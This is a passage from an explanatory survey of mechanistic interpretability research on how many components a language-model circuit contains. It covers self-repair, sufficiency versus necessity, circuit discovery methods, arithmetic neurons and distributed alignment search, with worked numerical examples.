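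If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a set is necessary exactly when it contains at least one member of every sufficient set, because otherwise removing it would leave some sufficient set intact. The size of the smallest sufficient set does not determine the size of the smallest necessary set, or vice versa. If each of ten components can produce the answer alone, the smallest sufficient set has one member and the smallest necessary set has ten. If the ten form a chain that breaks when any link is missing, the smallest sufficient set has ten members and the smallest necessary set has one.

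### Self-repair

The OR arrangement caused a practical problem in the IOI circuit, where backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. A circuit without the backups could still do the task, so a faithfulness test would not reveal that they were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added a separate completeness criterion, which requires a circuit to contain all the components the model uses for the task. They report that their circuit fails the hardest tests of their criteria.

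Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and measured each layer's importance both by what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit falls when they resample the layer's output. In most layers, resampling lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to lower the logit by at least that much because it can also disrupt later layers.

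In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found it for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

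Some of this compensation involves no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the other components' contributions grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 percent of self-repair, and they conclude that the rest is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

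Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one: the compensating components were already working against the ablated component in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these main neurons to various values between the one they take on a true statement and the one they take on its false counterpart, then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly along a straight line:

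contribution = constant + slope × dose

The dose is 1 when the main neurons keep their normal value, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 when they take the other statement's value. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 components. A component with a constant of 1 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with an ablated one would think that a backup had switched on, but the component's contribution is 1 − 1.5 × dose in all three cases.

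Zero, mean and resampling ablation each set the main neurons to a dose that depends on the prompt and that the researcher does not choose. This may explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test also followed a line, each with a negative slope.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to LayerNorm. This does not contradict the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because replacing a neuron's value with one from the opposite statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. Their main evidence comes from one task and one token position, so the linear relationship may not hold as well on other tasks or at other positions.

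### Pinning the components downstream

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw seems to make no difference, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, then the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

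Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they patch a component, they pin some downstream components to their original values so that those components cannot compensate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 without pinning and their backups scored 0.74. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which puts the name movers above their backups, as expected. The backups' score with pinning suggests that they contribute somewhat in the intact model too.

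Researchers seldom know in advance which components to pin, and they cannot test every combination. The search method JuntaLearner therefore learns which sets of heads to ablate together:

1. Give every head a score, initially the same for all.
2. Draw sets of heads at random, favoring those with high scores, and optionally choose downstream heads to pin.
3. Ablate each set and measure how much of the logit difference disappears.
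4. Raise the scores of heads in sets that caused large losses, then repeat with smaller sets.

For GPT-2 small, the standard schedule uses sets of 20, 10, 6, 3 and then 1 head. The large sets can reveal an OR because they sometimes include both a component and its backup. The small sets help separate the heads that matter from those that just appeared alongside them.

A large removal effect does not show that a circuit is specific to the task. Ablating only the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small destroys performance on every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested on that model. So they also measure task specificity, the circuit's removal effect on its own task minus its average effect on the other tasks. If removing a circuit eliminates 0.90 of the score on IOI and an average of 0.15 on the other tasks, its specificity is 0.75. The calculation caps the effect on the circuit's own task at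 1 and counts any improvement on another task as 0.

The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. Each entry in the table is the circuit recognition score of a curve over circuit sizes, averaged over the fifteen combinations of model and task.

| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Task specificity | Worst specificity |
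|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner's average advantage over exact patching of single heads was tiny. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner, exact patching and attribution patching scored within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner did better than all the other methods on all three measures and ran four to seven times faster than exact patching.

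The settings in the table pin no heads, because pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered removal effect and faithfulness. Pinning corrects the ranking in the IOI example, but it has not proved to be a better way to find circuits in general. Starting training with large sets of heads, rather than using single heads throughout, improved all three measures on all three models.

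The choice between sufficiency and necessity also matters in real models. Matryoshka Attribution, which trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, had higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner in eight of the fifteen cases. JuntaLearner, which trains by ablating the circuit itself, had a larger removal effect in twelve. On Qwen3-1.7B, integrated gradients matched the best removal effects on four of the five tasks but had negative specificity on three, because the method tended to select the same heads for different tasks.

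### Thirteen to lose and eight to keep

Oskin ran both experiments on single predictions of his GPT-2-sized model, counting neurons and attention dimensions instead of heads. For necessity, he ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, as he did for his count of 53. He then ablated more and more components from the top of the list, only at the position of the prediction, until the model's top token changed. This took a median of 13 components, excluding the predictions that survived every removal from the list. Ablating random components instead changed at most 5 percent of predictions at any of the sizes he tested.

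These ablations also produced self-repair. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their direct contributions.

The sufficiency search looks for a small set of components that can produce the same token when every other neuron and attention dimension at that position is set to zero. It starts with the set from the removal test. If the model doesn't produce the token, the search finds the kept component whose contribution has fallen the most and restores the components that normally supply its input. Once the token returns, the search removes every component that isn't needed to produce it.

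The median set had 8 of the model's 46,080 components. Eight random components produced the right token for none of the 115 predictions in this comparison. The eight components with the largest direct contributions produced it in only 7 percent of cases, probably because many of them had lost their inputs. This is another case of the AND arrangement, and it shows why taking components from the top of a ranking can greatly overestimate how many are enough.

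Zeroing most of a position also removes the components that support other answers, which could make the test too easy. Oskin checked this by keeping nothing at the position, and he excluded the 12 percent of predictions for which the model still gave the right token. He also kept each set in a different context, where the model normally predicts another token. Only 7 percent of the sets still produced their original token, so most of them depend on the context instead of forcing one answer. Restoring more components does not always recover the token, since failed searches had restored an average of 489.

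The figure of 8 still covers much less than it seems to, because Oskin zeroes components at only one token position and leaves all other positions intact. If a prediction depends on a name ten words earlier, the whole model can process that name, and an attention dimension in the set can then read the result. The count includes none of the components that processed the name. The IOI circuit, by contrast, includes heads that act at earlier positions, such as those that detect the repeated name.

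The search also relies on knowing the original token, because it checks at every step whether the model still produces it. It therefore proves that a small set exists for a given prediction, but it can't be used to identify in advance which components a new prompt will need. The set also only has to make the original token rank first, which is a weaker requirement than reproducing the model's probabilities.

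The difference between 13 and 8 means little. The 13 are the shortest section of one ranking that changes the answer, and a smaller necessary set may exist outside that order. The 8 come from a search that removes unneeded members, but this search may also miss the smallest set.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

Oskin repeated the sufficiency search, starting from random sets of components. The search succeeded on 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent before, and found sets of the same median size. But the two sets found for a prediction were often different. Their overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either set, was 0.31, while for random sets of the same sizes it would be 0.0004. About a fifth of the pairs had no component in common, so for those predictions the model contains at least two separate sets that can each produce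 the answer.

Larger circuits vary in the same way. Makou and colleagues used an algorithm called ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC goes through a model's edges and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. In the task they studied, the model reads a random sequence of words that ends by repeating its opening words, and should then predict the word that followed them the first time.

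Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction three times with new random words of similar frequency. In the smallest model, 68 to 73 percent of a circuit's edges appeared in all three circuits, compared with only 21 to 27 percent in the largest. Yet the circuits worked equally well. When tested on the words from another extraction, a circuit's accuracy was between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on its own words.

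ACDC can find different circuits for the same behavior when either of two edges is enough (an OR). It can remove whichever edge it tests first, but must then keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can alter which one it removes. Makou and colleagues compared circuits for rare and common words, and found that edges selected for only one frequency range helped almost as much with the other ranges. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two different methods.

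The circuits also passed a strict necessity test. Ablating the selected edges reduced accuracy to 0 for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 1 correct answer in 225 for the other six. Several different circuits can all be necessary if they share a component that the behavior requires. Suppose a behavior needs component C together with either A or B. The sets {C, A} and {C, B} are each sufficient, and each is also necessary because removing it removes C. Passing both tests therefore does not show that a circuit is the only one.

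The copying circuits seem to have a similar structure. ACDC selected edges for five word samples, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed. In the four larger models, the edges selected for at least three samples were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear for all five was too strict, because those edges recovered only 14 percent of the accuracy in the largest model.

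In very small networks, researchers can count the alternatives exactly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right output on all the test data. They then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

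The number of alternatives grew quickly with the size of the network. The median number of combinations of a circuit and an interpretation was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions. Language models learn many more tasks, so they may have fewer alternatives, but the Pythia results show that many can remain.

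The figure of 85 is high partly because Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal. Some of the 85 may be smaller working circuits with extra connections. However, they found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also question whether a circuit should be rejected for having one more node if it describes an entirely different computation.

### What "the" size can mean

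The size of the smallest sufficient set is well defined even if many sets have that size. Other reasonable definitions give different numbers. In the example where a behavior needs C together with A or B:

| Meaning of size | Components counted | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | C and either A or B | 2 |
| Smallest necessary set | C | 1 |
| Components in every smallest sufficient set | C | 1 |
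| Components in at least one smallest sufficient set | A, B and C | 3 |

The shortest explanation of one answer contains two components. Someone who wants to disable the behavior only needs to find C. A full account of how the model can produce the answer must include all three components.

In a large model, nobody can list every smallest set, so researchers estimate these sizes from repeated searches. The range of sizes and the overlap between circuits show how much the result depends on the search. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most extractions, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their tests. This could fail if a behavior needs only one of ten equivalent components, because each might appear in only a tenth of the circuits, and a majority vote would then discard them all.

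A published circuit size may also use a different definition than the reader expects. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit include eight backup heads because Wang and colleagues wanted a complete list, while Oskin's search removes every component that isn't needed for the answer.

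## From one prompt to a whole task

Oskin's search found a median of 8 components for a single prediction, while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have to work on thousands of sentences. The per-prompt size is the number of components the model uses on one prompt. The union size is the number of distinct components it uses on at least one prompt in a set, and it can be much larger.

If a share p of all prompts uses a component, the chance that at least one of m random prompts uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Adding up over all components gives:

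average per-prompt size = sum of p

expected union size after m prompts = sum of (1 − (1 − p)^m)

In an imaginary task A, every prompt uses the same 100 components, and each of 20 others is used by half of the prompts. In a second imaginary task, B, every prompt uses the same 60 components, and each of 10,000 others is used by one prompt in 200.

| Prompts | Union size, task A | Union size, task B |
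|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 549 |
| 100 | 120 | 4,002 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 9,993 |

A compact algorithm should behave like task A, and a large collection of narrow rules should behave like task B. The average circuit size per prompt can't distinguish these two cases.

### What averaging over prompts hides

Most circuit searches average each component's attribution score over all the prompts and keep the components with the highest averages, instead of computing a union. Suppose one neuron has an effect of 1 on 2 percent of prompts and none on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.05 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.02 and 0.05, so the second ranks higher, although the first has twenty times the effect on the prompts it affects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) warn in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaged scores may recover only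 part of a mechanism that is active on few prompts.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reduces this problem by ranking neurons on their mean effect plus one standard deviation. In the example, this raises the first neuron's score to 0.16 and leaves the second's at 0.05.

A ranking cannot help identify a component that no prompt in the sample uses. For example, among subtraction problems with two numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative results, only 1 in 151 has two equal numbers. About half of all random samples of 100 such problems therefore contain no equal pair, and could easily miss a neuron that responds only to equal numbers.

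Averaging also helps because it removes noise from the scores. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) compared the two approaches on IOI, using circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Circuits built from one prompt's scores recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit built from averaged scores recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance on the whole set.

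### The arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues' study of arithmetic gives the most detailed example of a task that seems to depend on many narrow rules. For each of the four operators, they took 200 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly and used half to find components and the other half to test them.

The first experiments patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using values from another randomly chosen arithmetic problem. Only a few attention heads mattered much. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onward produce the answer.

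Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in those sixteen layers one at a time and ranked them by average effect. For each operator, keeping the 200 highest-ranked neurons per layer and replacing the others with their means was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons, or 1.4 percent of the 229,376 in those layers. The count excludes the attention heads and the earlier MLP layers.

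The faithfulness score is fairly lenient. It starts from the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is still 0.95.

To find out what the neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each one's activation on every pair of numbers and compared the pattern with several kinds of rule:

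- a number or the result lies in a certain range;
- it leaves a certain remainder, such as 0 after division by 8;
- it has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place;
- the two numbers are equal;
- the result belongs to a small set of unrelated values (for division only).

A neuron matched a rule that applies to k problems if more than 60 percent of the k problems on which the neuron was most active fit the rule. For rules about the result, the matching also depended on how much the neuron raises the logit of the right answer. In total, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. The criterion is loose, since nearly 40 percent of a neuron's strongest activations can fall outside its rule.

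Nikankin and colleagues ran two knockout tests to check whether the rules matter. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They say it did not fall further on the problems that fit because some neurons don't respond to some problems that fit their rule, and because other rules also help with each problem.

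In the second test, they used a problem's numbers and result to predict which rules should apply to it, then ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random neurons whose rules did not apply. They repeated the test on Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training, and ablating 25 neurons per layer was always enough to bring accuracy close to zero. A single problem therefore depends heavily on far fewer neurons than the 200 per layer that cover an operator.

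Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. The model's mistakes therefore don't seem to come from a lack of rules.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) partly explain in *Circuit Tracing* why arithmetic needs narrow parts. A neuron or learned feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs. Suppose one receives a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for those two problems equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of these, although neither adds up to 5. Detecting a sum of 5 therefore requires an intermediate step, and the intermediate features they found are narrow, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

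### The union over four operators

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45 percent of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. If taken literally, this would mean 1,440 unique neurons out of each operator's 3,200, or 5,760 across the four operators. The other 1,760 in each set would add between 1,760 neurons (if all four operators share each one) and 3,520 (if only two do). The union of the four sets would be about 7,500 to 9,300 neurons.

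However, the detailed comparison of these same sets gives an average overlap of 54 percent between two operators, measured as shared neurons divided by neurons in either set. The 45 percent appears to be the remainder, which is a share of the two operators' combined set rather than of one operator's neurons.

The union of two sets follows from their sizes and their overlap:

union size = (size of first set + size of second set) / (1 + overlap)

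For two operators, this gives 6,400 / 1.54, or about 4,160 neurons, of which about 2,240 are in both sets. Two operators share about 70 percent of their neurons, so at most 30 percent of an operator's neurons can be unique to it.

If every pair of operators overlaps by the average amount, the union for all four contains between about 4,200 and 6,100 neurons. The low figure applies if the third and fourth operators add no new neurons, and the high figure applies if all four share the same 2,240 neurons and each adds 960 of its own. Covering four operators therefore takes 1.3 to 1.9 times as many neurons as covering one, compared with 2.3 to 2.9 times on the literal reading.

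Nikankin and colleagues list every attention head needed for each operator, which gives an exact count of the union. Addition, subtraction and division need 6 heads each, and multiplication needs 20. Three heads serve all four operators, and the union contains 22 heads.

| Order in which the operators are added | Union size after each one |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, division, multiplication | 6, 8, 10, 22 |
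| Multiplication, addition, subtraction, division | 20, 22, 22, 22 |

The union seems to grow sharply at the end in the first order and to level off almost immediately in the second, so a curve of union size needs to be averaged over many orders.

### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and Barez searched for circuits that explain a model's answer to one question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The counterfactual prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit has to explain how the question affects the choice.

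Because ordinary faithfulness can take extreme values on single prompts, Wu and Barez use a bounded version:

score = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − counterfactual|, 1)

Here each term is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. A circuit that overshoots the model's value has its score lowered as much as one that falls short by the same amount, and no circuit can score below 0.

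Their search computes edge scores for the original question and for nine paraphrases. It builds one circuit from each of the ten sets of scores, tests all ten on the original question and keeps the best. With 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3 percent), these circuits scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits built from the original question's scores alone needed 200,000 edges, more than half of the model's total, to score as well. A researcher who used only the simpler search would have concluded that exam questions need forty times as many edges.

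Luck explains little of the result, even though choosing the best of ten circuits favors lucky ones. The best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. But 5,000 edges don't fully account for an answer, because a score of 0.6 leaves much of the model's behavior unexplained.

Single-prompt circuits also vary when the prompt stays the same. For one IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each. One was built from that sentence's own scores, five from the scores of similar sentences, and one from scores averaged over 1,000 sentences. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven circuits, and they interpret these as a shared core. The differences in the remaining edges show that a union of circuits can grow because the search finds different circuits, even if the model always does the same thing.

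In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, can reconstruct the top of the model's output distribution (the most likely next tokens).

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic count learned features instead of edges between heads and MLP layers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features help reconstruct the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs, and its edges are the direct effects between nodes.

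About a hundred features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. With their default settings, the pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behavior. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The researchers then group similar nodes by hand. In one prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters, so the researchers treat the three features as one. A published diagram with a dozen boxes can therefore represent a much larger graph.

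Like RelP, the method takes the attention weights as given, so the graphs don't show why a head attended to one token instead of another. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of research summaries, only about 25 percent of prompts yield satisfying insight. Published graphs may therefore overrepresent behaviors with simple explanations.

Some individual results are convincing. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicts.

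### Other phrasings and harder versions

Widening a task could add few components or many. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI and addition. The variants differ in complexity (two or three people), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters). For each variant, they found a circuit with 5 percent of the model's edges and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing on a related variant if it performed worse than that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

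| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

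If only one circuit of a pair works on both variants, that circuit may contain everything the other variant needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. Adding the easier variant to the task then does not necessarily enlarge the circuit. The best evidence that a new phrasing requires new components comes from the seven pairs in which each circuit fails on the other variant.

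Another experiment by Rai and colleagues shows that fixing the circuit size can hide this growth. They searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, again with 5 percent of the edges. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as for the circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on entity binding alone. Yet each single-task circuit failed on the other task, with scores of 0.12 and −0.17.

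The mixed circuit has 43 percent as many edges as the addition circuit but does addition equally well. Most of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary or replaceable, which is why a smaller circuit could also do a second task. To measure how many more edges a broader task requires, researchers need to compare the smallest circuits that reach a fixed performance target.

Rai and colleagues also tried to separate mechanisms automatically by grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. This completely separated different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the circuits found from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

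One study of protein models does compare sizes at a fixed target. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units of a protein, much as a language model predicts words. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) tested the model ESM-3 on proteins in which a segment occurs twice, with one amino acid hidden in one of the copies. Reaching 85 percent faithfulness took about 14 percent of the heads and MLP layers when the copies were identical, and about 17 percent when they differed by mutations.

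The larger circuit contained most of the smaller one and also worked on identical repeats, while the smaller one did not fully work on approximate repeats. Handling approximate repeats therefore required about a fifth more components rather than a second circuit. But Pomerants and colleagues used only the cases that the model gets right, which are 99 percent of natural identical repeats and 79 percent of approximate ones, so the hardest cases might require more components.

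### Other formats and other subjects

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* gives Llama-3-8B the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. It ranks the neurons from layer 16 onward separately for each format, then takes those near the top of all three lists. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons came close to full faithfulness when each list had 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Faithfulness improved more gradually for multiplication and division. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

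The overlap between the three lists was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer. The most important neurons are therefore the most widely shared, and a stricter faithfulness target would add more neurons that matter for only one format. Part of the decline could be noise, since small effects are harder to rank reliably.

For calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another, the study also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The study concludes that such failures come from wrong activations in shared neurons rather than from separate circuits. But neurons in late layers help produce the answer, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer, even if the original mistake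 occurred earlier.

All of these tests left the attention heads and the first sixteen layers intact. The model presumably uses those parts to work out what a word problem is asking, so the union of components needed across formats could grow there without changing the count. The study cites earlier work in which a small set of attention connections that carries numbers to the final position failed on word problems and code.

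Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared whole circuits of edges on ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words overlapped relatively strongly. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words were much less similar, although the expression is the same. The task therefore seems to affect the circuit more than the symbols in the prompt do.

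Arithmetic circuits overlapped little with circuits for language tasks such as subject–verb agreement, and mostly failed on those tasks. The circuits for finding the first operation to carry out in an expression and for finding the main word of a phrase also failed on each other's task, even though both tasks depend on structure.

Kisako and colleagues tested three rules for circuit size: the top 2.5 percent of edges, the top 5 percent, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. The separation held under all three and was clearest under the faithfulness rule. With 2.5 percent of the edges, circuits for spelling out expressions could also do some arithmetic, probably because they contained edges that spelling did not need.

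When circuits overlap little, their union is nearly as large as their sizes added together. But Kisako and colleagues caution that a few shared edges may have a large effect on several tasks, so low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits are independent.

### Whether the union levels off

None of these studies plots union size against the number of prompts, so they do not show whether the union stops growing far below the size of the model. It must stop eventually, because a model has a finite number of components, but it might first grow to include most of them.

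For narrow tasks, the union of components probably stops growing as more prompts are added. There are only 100 combinations of two last digits, so a feature for 6 plus 9 is relevant to about one random addition problem in 100. A sample of 500 problems has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one. Other phrasings often reuse existing components, as with repeated sequences and mutated proteins. But the results for entity binding and for language versus arithmetic suggest that the union starts to grow again when the task widens. Ordinary text has no obvious limit on the number of special cases.

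An experiment to measure this could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare sets of prompts with increasing task breadth: one template with different names, several phrasings of one task, several tasks, and ordinary text.
2. Find a small circuit for each of about 1,000 prompts per set, always with the same unit, replacement values and faithfulness target.
3. Add the prompts in many random orders and plot the average number of distinct components.
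4. Repeat the search many times on a single prompt, to see how much the union grows from variation in the search alone.
5. Keep only the union from the first few hundred prompts and measure its faithfulness on new ones.

The same data would also predict how fast the union is still growing. If k components have appeared in exactly one of m prompts, the next prompt should add about k/m new components. In task B, about 3,040 components would have appeared in exactly one prompt after 100 prompts, so the next prompt should add about 30. In task A, it should add almost none.

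The union of components found across prompts may keep growing even if the task doesn't need them all, because the search may pick different interchangeable components on different prompts. The experiment should therefore also look for the smallest single circuit that reaches the target on every prompt, and compare its size with the union's at each number of prompts.

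## Counting dimensions instead of components

Many components can work together to do something simple. Suppose 1,000 neurons in one MLP layer each add 0.01 to the residual stream along the same direction whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. It takes 900 of them to reach 90 percent of the total, yet later layers receive only one number from them, the position along that direction. The dimension of a behavior at a given place in the model is the number of independent directions that carry the information there, so the dimension in this example is 1.

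The outputs of n neurons in one layer can vary in at most n directions, so the dimension at the layer's output cannot exceed the neuron count, though it can be far smaller. These directions need not line up with the coordinates of the residual stream.

The dimension also depends on the layer where one measures it. The logit difference between "have" and "has" depends almost entirely on one direction in the final vector. Any choice between two fixed answers therefore has a dimension of about 1 just before the output, however complicated the computation that led to it. The measure is only informative at earlier layers, where the vectors still contain intermediate results.

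### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard way to find such directions. DAS starts from a hypothesis written as a small program with an intermediate variable, such as "the price is above the lower limit".

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
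2. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and save the vector at that place from each run.
3. Multiply both vectors by the same rotation matrix, which expresses them in new coordinates.
4. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotate back, and finish the base run.
5. Compare the output with what the program outputs on the base prompt when its variable takes the value from the source prompt.
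6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree, keep the model's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's output changes (or stays the same) as the program predicts. The measured dimension is the smallest k that reaches a chosen accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two results, and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives the hidden values −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first hidden value from the source to the base makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". It should have changed to "true" if that value stood for p.

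Turning both hidden pairs back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when turned forward again. The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted. Each variable has one dimension, which is spread across both hidden values.

The first experiments used small networks. One network, with 16 neurons per layer, checked whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. Accuracy was 88 percent with 1 dimension for each of two variables, 97 percent with 2, and 100 percent with 8, though at 8 the two variables together use the entire layer. The best search over groups of whole neurons reached 60 percent, where chance is about 50 percent.

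The last few percent of accuracy also required many more dimensions in the language model BERT after it was trained on a task about whether one sentence implies another. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 96 percent with 64 dimensions per variable, but reaching 100 percent took 256.

A subspace can also pass the test without representing exactly what its label suggests. In BERT, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so it stored the two words but not necessarily the relation between them. The equality subspace in the smaller network did not split this way.

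### Learning the number of dimensions

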